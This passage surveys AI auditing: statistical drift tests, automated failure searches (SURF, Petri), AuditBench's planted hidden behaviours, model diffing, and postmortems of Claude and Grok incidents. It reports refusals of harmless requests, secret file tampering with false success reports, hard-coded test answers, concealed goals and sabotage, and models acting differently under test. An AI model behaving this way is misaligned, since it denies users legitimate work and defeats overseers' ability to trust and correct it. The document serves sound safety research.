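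The alarm does not show whether a change is for the worse. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues compared Llama with Aya, which was trained for many languages and translated better. The test detected a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. After an alarm, an auditor has to look at the scores to see which way they moved.

The method is also unlikely to find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, because ordinary test prompts won't contain the trigger. It needs a reliable scoring function, which researchers do not yet have for deception or for deliberately poor performance on tests. The auditor must still be able to query the certified version, and must trust that the company is not serving auditors a different model from the one other users get.

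Choosing a tolerance is difficult because companies can legitimately serve the same model in many ways, which may produce slightly different outputs. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "no change" as a range of acceptable variation instead of an exact match. Its audit kept false alarms within its target on all 26 ordinary, honest services it tested. It could detect a provider that substituted another model for 10% of requests, using a few hundred test requests that cost only cents.

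### Looking for the weakest group

A system can meet its target on average and still fail badly for some users or topics. Auditors often look for these weak spots by choosing each test case based on the last few results, and stop after 10 to 50 cases. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid here, because both the choice of cases and the stopping point depend on the data. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use betting to make such audits statistically valid.

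These audits test two claims at once. The first is that the model meets a performance target in every group that makes up at least a chosen share of cases, such as 5%. The second is that the auditor's search strategy will settle on a failing group within m observations. If the evidence refutes the first claim, the model has a weak group, and if it refutes the second, the model has passed this particular audit.

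An auditor can reject the claim that the model is robust at any time, but can pass the model only when the budget runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can pass it sooner, because the search might still find a failure at the last moment. They also prove that, as the budget grows, a pass becomes evidence that the model is robust everywhere, provided the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find a failing group if one exists. Few real auditors could show that their strategy meets this condition.

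In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a set of difficult science questions to simulate models with chemistry weaknesses of different sizes. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it with as few as 15 to 25 answers. For an auditor who didn't know, the best method was to keep updating a prediction of where the model would fail and bet accordingly. Plans fixed in advance, such as sampling evenly across subjects and education levels, did much worse, often missing the weakness and passing the faulty model.

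Those passes were mathematically correct, because the plans had failed to find a weak group. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could still misread such a pass as a sign that the model is robust. When the simulated model had no weakness, the stronger auditors needed more observations to pass it, because they were better at finding the cases it handled worst. A quick pass can therefore be a sign of a weak audit. A published pass is hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports the search strategy, the budget and the smallest group the audit covered.

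The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An audit that compared only the average with the 83% target would have passed it. The adaptive auditor had no access to the category labels, but it learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

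Testing would quickly expose a group as weak as the worst category. If the auditor bets on 58% agreement against a target of 83%, each error multiplies the wealth by 0.42/0.17, or about 2.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.58/0.83, or about 0.7. If agreement really is 58%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 17 cases on average, so most of the effort goes into finding the group.

### Auditing as continuous monitoring

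Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors monitor deployed systems continuously instead of testing them once. The auditors would define constraints for desired properties, such as fairness, safety and legal compliance, and keep estimating the risk that the system violates each one. If a risk exceeded an acceptable level, the developer would intervene, and the findings would guide the next update. The audit would count as a success if the updated model then passed.

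The proposal depends on a measurable definition of each constraint. In the betting test, someone has to decide when X equals 1, and there is still no agreed rule for safety. One auditor might count any answer that gives a drug dose as dangerous medical advice, while another counts only wrong doses. They could run the same valid test on the same answers and reach opposite conclusions, much as ProPublica and Northpointe did over COMPAS. The 5% limit on false alarms doesn't prevent this kind of disagreement. Vadlamani and colleagues suggest borrowing from environmental and financial law, where regulators have written specific rules for specific uses, but don't define safety themselves.

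Continuous monitoring also depends on statistical assumptions that live data may not meet. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied a betting-based monitor on software that forecast things like traffic and electricity use. The monitor's guarantee requires the scores it tracks to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. On simulated data that met this condition, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm. On real data that the researchers had not altered, all 135 runs did, although a 5% false-alarm limit would allow only about seven.

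Real data may contain real changes, but Han and Qu also fed the whole system artificial data with no drift, and the monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs. The forecasting software kept adjusting itself as it ran, which was enough to break the assumption. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who deploys such a monitor first run it on data where nothing is wrong and publish the number of alarms.

Live chatbot conversations could cause trouble similar to that with forecasting software. If a trick for getting dangerous answers spreads on social media and thousands of people try it within an hour, failures will arrive in a cluster. The betting test requires the probability of failure, given what has happened so far, to stay at or below p0 at every step, so a cluster can trigger an alarm even if the monthly average is within the limit. An auditor who draws test queries at random from a fixed set largely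 avoids the problem, but learns less about what real users are experiencing.

### From a significant result to a cause

If the wealth reaches its threshold, the auditor has good evidence that the system fails more often than claimed, or that it no longer behaves like the certified version. The cause could still be new weights, a rewritten system prompt, a faulty filter or a different server, since an outside auditor sees only changed answers in each case.

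*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to detect changes in models that companies serve over the internet. The researchers send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and record the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Hourly checks of one model would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. In tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. It needs grey-box access, meaning that the service must reveal these probabilities, and only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, did so.

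They watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method could not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so they asked some of the providers. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details. Occasionally they could infer a likely cause from the data. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so the provider had probably altered the tokenizer, the software that converts text to and from tokens, rather than the model.

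*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same group that works with black-box access. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model can alter which one is more likely. Over 23 days, the group monitored 53 services and found eight lasting changes. They could fully explain one of them, because the provider, Together AI, had announced in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for the model Mistral-7B-Instruct to a larger model.

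## Automated search for unknown failures

A statistical test can measure a failure only after someone has described it, and some failures are too strange to predict. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, "Is 5+8=13?" The model replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. To find failures like this, auditors use other AI models to write many prompts, read the answers and follow up on anything odd. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's three ways of measuring alignment, along with fixed tests and monitoring.

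### How SURF searches for prompts

Murray and colleagues think many of these odd answers come from how developers assemble post-training data. Each collection of examples teaches one behaviour, but it can also contain accidental patterns. If the coding examples all use formal language, for instance, the model may learn to answer formal requests with code. The researchers built SURF, which searches for such errors with black-box access to the model, and TURF, which traces them to the training data.

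SURF works in rounds:

1. The auditor writes a rubric, a plain-language description of the failure that also explains when the behaviour would be appropriate. One rubric describes wrongly contradicting the user.
2. SURF draws up to five attributes from a large stock. An attribute is a short description of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues extracted theirs from the questions in a public training dataset. In the first round, every attribute is equally likely.
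3. A model writes a prompt that fits all the attributes drawn. SURF typically produces 360 prompts per round and sends each one to the model under audit.
4. Another model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 is meant to indicate an unambiguous failure.
5. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and uses their scores to decide which attributes to draw in the next round.

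The weight of an attribute is the total score of the kept prompts that used it:

weight of attribute a = sum of the scores of all kept prompts that used a

Suppose SURF has kept three prompts, with scores of 90, 80 and 30. The first two demand a yes-or-no answer, the first is also about physics, and the third is about cooking. The yes-or-no attribute gets a weight of 170 (90 + 80), physics 90 and cooking 30. In the next round, SURF writes more prompts like the high-scoring ones, because it draws the yes-or-no attribute 59% of the time (170/290), physics 31% and cooking 10%.

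If none of the kept prompts used an attribute, its weight becomes zero and it drops out, so each search narrows quickly and could miss failures elsewhere. Murray and colleagues typically run 15 searches in parallel, because different searches settle on different kinds of prompt. In one search for wrongful contradictions, a model was asked whether it remembered an article of China's Veterans' Law and called the question "a fabricated jailbreak attempt", an answer the judge scored 91.

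### What SURF found

In February 2026, Murray and colleagues reported results for seven models and five behaviours that are often useful but were out of place here. For each combination they took 75 outputs from the search and counted how many violated the rubric:

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Ignoring the user's other needs, such as distress | Wrongly contradicting the user | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
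|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 12% | 52% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 91% | 39% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 39% | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 63% | 23% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 88% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 60% | 13% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 100% | 85% | 47% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused a routine programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 read the message as "an amusing little riddle".

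The percentages describe the search's best finds and do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. With 360 prompts a round, 20 rounds and 15 parallel searches, SURF would try 108,000 prompts to produce its 75 outputs. If one in a thousand of those prompts led to a needless refusal, there would be 108 refusals, enough to fill all 75 outputs and give a score of 100%. Low scores are also hard to interpret. SURF found few cases of unneeded mathematics, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been worse at finding them.

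They also checked whether the failures were flukes. In nine experiments, they took the top 45 prompts, had each reworded 20 times without changing its substance, and collected 100 answers to every rewording. Except in the mathematics experiment, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording reduced it only slightly.

Certain kinds of prompt cause these failures repeatedly, but to estimate the harm in ordinary use, an auditor also needs to know how often people write such prompts. If a model fails on 40% of prompts of a certain kind, but only one user message in 100,000 is of that kind, the failure occurs about four times per million messages. The company can check how common such prompts are in its stored conversations, but an outside auditor usually can't.

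### A catalogue of strange behaviour

Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, ran a similar search on six newer open-weight models. One method evolved prompts using white-box access, and the other generated and tested many prompts. By July 2026 they had found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user with large medical bills to end his life for his family's sake, and gave a suicide helpline number in the same answer.

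When Chowdhury and colleagues sent the prompts again, some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers and others almost every time. They don't know why DeepSeek switched to Russian or why Qwen encouraged suicide. They hope other researchers will investigate by changing parts of the prompts, examining training data or looking inside the models.

The work of Chowdhury and colleagues also shows how much an automated search depends on its judge. A search that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep the judge's mistakes. For example, an early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. The researchers had people review the transcripts the search found, and revised each rubric until the judge consistently agreed with the reviewers.

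### Investigator agents

SURF finds unexpected examples of a kind of failure that the auditor has already described. An investigator agent, an AI model given tools and told to find out what is wrong with another model, can start without that description. It chooses its own questions as it goes.

In July 2025, Anthropic tested such an agent on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Three of four human teams had previously discovered the goal. The agent, which could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity, succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

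Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations at once to look for anything concerning. It found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

Anthropic later released Petri, a public tool for this kind of broad search. The researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. Anthropic explains that an automated agent then tests the model in long conversations with simulated users and tools, after which Petri scores and summarises the model's behaviour. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Once a search finds a specific behaviour, auditors can use a second tool, Bloom, to study it in depth. Anthropic uses Bloom to measure the proportion of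 generated test conversations in which the behaviour's score passes a threshold.

Petri's simulations have become more realistic, which matters because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and code. On their measure of how hard it is to distinguish an audit from real use, the average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on the coding tasks did not change significantly. In May 2026 Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The new version has an add-on, Dish, that Anthropic says lets researchers run tests with the model's real system prompt and harness.

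### AuditBench: searching for faults that researchers planted

When auditors search an ordinary model for failures, they cannot tell which ones they missed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with known faults for *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations. Others depend on the context, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

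Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Transcripts.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models described their hidden behaviour when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a post that models trained on transcripts did so on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on 51%. To make the models harder to audit, they trained them not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave the models examples of answers with the confession removed. KTO also penalised answers that confessed, and cut the rates to about 1% and 2% respectively. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting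 them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model graded at least one guess as correct. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations, with 16 runs on each target, or 896 runs per configuration.

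Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer, and the target continues from there. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside any chat. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which another model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

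| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three prompting tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and the results of a Petri search | 30.9% |

The scoring is generous because an agent can succeed despite submitting nine wrong guesses, and it doesn't have to pick a final answer. Several of the 14 behaviours, including flattery and invented citations, are well-known chatbot faults, so an agent could get some right just by listing common problems. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it came out, and a stronger investigator might do better. The comparison between tools is probably more informative than any single success rate.

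White-box tools, which use the target's internal activations, had mixed results. On models trained on documents and given SFT to discourage confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on equivalent models trained on transcripts. After KTO training, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document models and 3.8 on transcript models. One white-box tool, which alters the target's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The best black-box tools outperformed the white-box ones, but this alone doesn't settle the dispute over whether auditors need white-box access.

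The agent's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model. Averaged over all tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours in document models with SFT but only 22.2% in transcript models with KTO. With scaffolded text completion, it found 86.6% and 82.6% in the two groups of document models, but the tool's overall average of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript models. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A test that used only document models would have greatly overstated the reliability of scaffolded text completion.

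### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Before running the full experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues separately checked whether some tools' output contained information that pointed to the hidden behaviour. A tool could pass this check without improving the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often underuse helpful tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. Scaffolding helps because it runs the tool many times, whether or not the agent calls it.

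A tool can also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, agents questioned the target about a third as often as they did with chat alone. Half of these agents spent their questions on ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the implanted behaviours, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Petri did help agents identify some behaviours, such as a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users, which they identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But they identified the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone.

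Finally, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features, identified features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never tried the specific situation that would have exposed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents reported this as sycophancy.

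Evidence can also get lost when auditors summarise a large search. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor who didn't know which was which had two hours to study the results of a Petri search of about 2,100 conversations.

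The automated report and its average scores exposed only one saboteur. The human found all three by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores, and was more than 97% confident about each. Petri had correctly flagged most of the individual acts of sabotage, but the summary and averages obscured them. If ten conversations out of 2,000 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04, barely above the average without any sabotage.

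The test was easier than a search for something unknown, since the auditor knew he was looking for saboteurs and the models had not been trained to hide. But it was harder in that even the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

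Human reviewers can also rely too much on the AI agents they are supposed to check. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to provoke failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents. With help, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the agents' judgements and draft reports with little change.

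### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If an auditor has an earlier version of a model, or the model a company built it from, they can focus the search on what has changed. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show which lines of code differ between two versions of a program. Model diffing is meant to find differences that nobody thought to score, whereas the behavioural shift test by Richter and colleagues can detect that two versions differ on a chosen score, such as toxicity.

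The simplest way to compare two versions of a model is to give both the same prompts and have a language model describe how their answers differ. Another way is to use sparse autoencoders to look for features that appear more often with one version than the other. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved version of the simple method performed about as well as the autoencoder method, and typically described behaviour at a more abstract level. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to models with different architectures by learning a common set of features for both. This is useful because new models often have a new architecture and therefore no direct predecessor.

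Two newer diffing methods improved on earlier results in AuditBench, according to *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. The first subtracts the original model's weights from those of the altered one. The difference is a set of large tables of numbers, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits each table into separate directions of change, ordered by size:

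altered weights − original weights = largest change + second largest change + …

The method keeps only the largest, on the theory that the implanted behaviour is concentrated there and that much of the rest is noise. It did much better than previous methods on models trained on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models trained on transcripts.

The second method, adversarial decoding, compares the scores that the original and altered models give to each possible next word and exaggerates the differences. The text can then include words that the altered model favours slightly more than the original does but would otherwise almost never choose. This method performed about as well as the first. It doesn't need the weights, and it can work without the original model by comparing the altered model's scores with and without a safety-related prompt.

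A November 2026 method made progress on transcript models by looking at how quickly a model learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the training adjust only a small, random part of the parameters that it would normally change. If the model already has a hidden tendency to behave that way, this limited training should be enough to bring it out. They measure the effect as a ratio:

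recovered elicitability = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

A ratio near 1 means that limited training worked almost as well as full training. Kane and colleagues measured this ratio for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Chowdhury and colleagues had found falsely claiming to have run code. With training limited to 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two that the earlier search had not found: lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

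The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were based on. All seven had been trained on transcripts and then trained with KTO not to confess, the combination that was hardest to audit in the Llama experiments. The examples only had to relate to the hidden behaviour. To test the model that opposes AI regulation, for instance, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful AI quickly.

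However, Kane and colleagues chose AuditBench models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they did not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. To use the method, an auditor must also be able to retrain the model and have a guess about what might be wrong with it. An auditor could use it to check an investigator agent's ten guesses, which would address one weakness of AuditBench's scoring, but it would not reveal which situations trigger the behaviour.

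### Planted faults and natural ones

Almost all these success rates come from faults that researchers planted, and natural faults may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse, which would make the planted faults unrealistically easy to find, especially with white-box tools and model diffing.

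Other features of AuditBench may make it too hard. Its models were trained not to reveal their behaviour, whereas most of the failures that SURF found, such as refusing a harmless request, appear as soon as someone sends the right prompt. An AuditBench agent must also identify one particular behaviour, while an auditor of an ordinary model can report any serious problem. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing faults, so an agent could find a real problem and get no credit for it.

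Searches have found natural failures in models in public use, including serious ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to explore simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory had to run an experiment that, in the simulated records, it had earlier opposed. In that role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced an essential file with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded.

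Lynch and colleagues then ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro tampered secretly in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did. These rates can't be used to rank the models, because they had developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have provoked other models. The samples are also small. At 95% confidence, a model that never tampered secretly in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. Broader searches give much lower figures. *Gram* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's own auditing tool, also called Gram, found misbehaviour by Gemini models in about 2% to 3% of runs across 17 simulated situations that encourage sabotage.

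These finds partly answer the objection, since they show that automated search catches some failures that nobody planted. They can't show what share of such failures it catches, because nobody has a complete list. Some of the failures it misses become known only after an incident. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic concluded that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

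Anthropic's auditors had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. The company has since added one to its tests. An agent that invents its own scenarios might have come up with this one, but the number of possible scenarios is practically unlimited. AuditBench's success rates can help an auditor choose between tools, but a 58% success rate on planted faults doesn't mean a search will find 58% of the faults in a real model. The same tool's success rate on planted faults ranged from about 31% to more than 80% depending on how the researchers had trained the model, and nobody knows which kind of training produces faults most like natural ones.

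## Tracing a failure to prompts, software and serving

A deployed system can start to behave differently while its model's weights stay the same, because the company can change the system prompt, the harness or the servers at any time. An investigator with inside access therefore keeps the weights fixed and checks whether the failure still appears and disappears as these other parts change.

Sorting complaints by date, platform, product and software version helps investigators narrow the search. If one product fails while another works with the same weights, the cause is probably something that only the failing product has. Investigators then try to reproduce the failure and, if they succeed, change one component at a time. Two postmortems from Anthropic show how this works in practice and how it can go wrong.

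### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into reports that Claude's answers had got worse. It published its findings in April, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The problems affected Claude Code, which is the company's programming agent, and two related products, but not the API, through which other companies' software sends requests directly to the models. This pointed away from the weights, since the API serves the same models. Anthropic eventually found three causes:

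| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning deleted from resumed sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| New system prompt line asking for shorter text | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Each change affected a different group of users. In early April, someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing, while someone who kept the default effort and returned to an idle session could have had two problems at once. None of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, and then another began. Together, the complaints looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in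 feedback.

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately. In its tests, medium effort had made the model slightly less capable but much faster, and the company announced the change to users within the product. Most users didn't change the setting, and some complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The cause was known from the start, but these complaints were mixed in with the others.

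The second change was harder to diagnose. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. To save time and money, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it on every later turn. Claude continued working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

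Two unrelated experiments made the bug difficult to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Although the engineers kept the weights fixed, they were not using quite the same system as the people complaining. The bug had already got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

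The system prompt line told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without seeing any decline. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line.

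This is the only one of the three attributions for which Anthropic reports a measured effect from an ablation, but the result isn't conclusive. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance, although chance is less likely to explain the same drop in two models. Anthropic also says the line caused the damage "in combination with other prompt changes", so removing it from a different prompt might have had a different effect.

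Small drops are also easy to miss. Suppose a model passes 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. If each prompt were tested on a separate random sample of tasks, that difference would need about 1,800 tasks per prompt to reach significance at the 5% level, and about twice as many to be detected reliably. Running both prompts on the same tasks would reduce the number needed.

### Three bugs in the servers

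Seven months earlier, Anthropic had traced another wave of complaints to the serving infrastructure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, explains that the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Three bugs overlapped:

- From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests.
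- From 25 August, a configuration error on servers that used Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens triggered a fault in the TPU compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The system could then lose the most probable token altogether.

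On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but the company did not immediately connect them to the change. The change had made an old bug much more common without introducing a new one, so an engineer who looked only for a faulty update on that date would have found nothing wrong.

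Average rates also understated how often some users were affected, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while the share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted on Bedrock never rose above 0.18%.

The compiler fault had been present for months. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they took to be the root cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The bug appeared only sometimes, depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers isolated it in a short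 piece of code that gave the right answer on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic distinguished how strong its evidence was for each model. It confirmed the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 and had user reports consistent with the bug for Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems. In 2026, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. These faults were in the products built around the model, so tests designed to catch a broken server might not have helped.

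### Grok's offensive posts

Both accounts are Anthropic's own, but they include dates, affected models and, in the 2026 case, the exact wording of the prompt line. xAI gave far fewer verifiable details after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X in July 2025.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July fed an obsolete set of instructions into Grok for 16 hours. xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three lines responsible. These lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

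A chatbot told to match the tone of a hateful thread could plausibly produce hateful replies, but the quoted statement doesn't include test prompts or failure rates with and without each line. It also doesn't specify whether any one line was enough or all three were needed. xAI then removed the obsolete code and restructured the whole system, so even if the posts stopped after the repair, that wouldn't show which lines had caused them.

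Before the statement came out, people had suggested other causes. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said Grok had been too eager to please its users. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a recent line in Grok's public instructions that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted that line but did not include it among the three it later blamed.

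xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since the "white genocide" incident in May. By its own account, though, the harmful instructions arrived through a separate piece of code, so readers of the published prompt may have had no way to see them. xAI's explanation could well be correct. Only xAI had the weights, the old instructions and the software needed to test it.

### Why outputs alone cannot identify the cause

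Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, calls this difficulty the inference attribution problem, inference being the process of running a trained model. A user sees the combined effect of the weights and of a serving policy, which here means any rule that alters the model's probabilities before the system picks a token. Let P(w) be the probability that the weights give to token w, and let s(w) be a score that the policy adds:

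served probability of w is proportional to P(w) × e^s(w)

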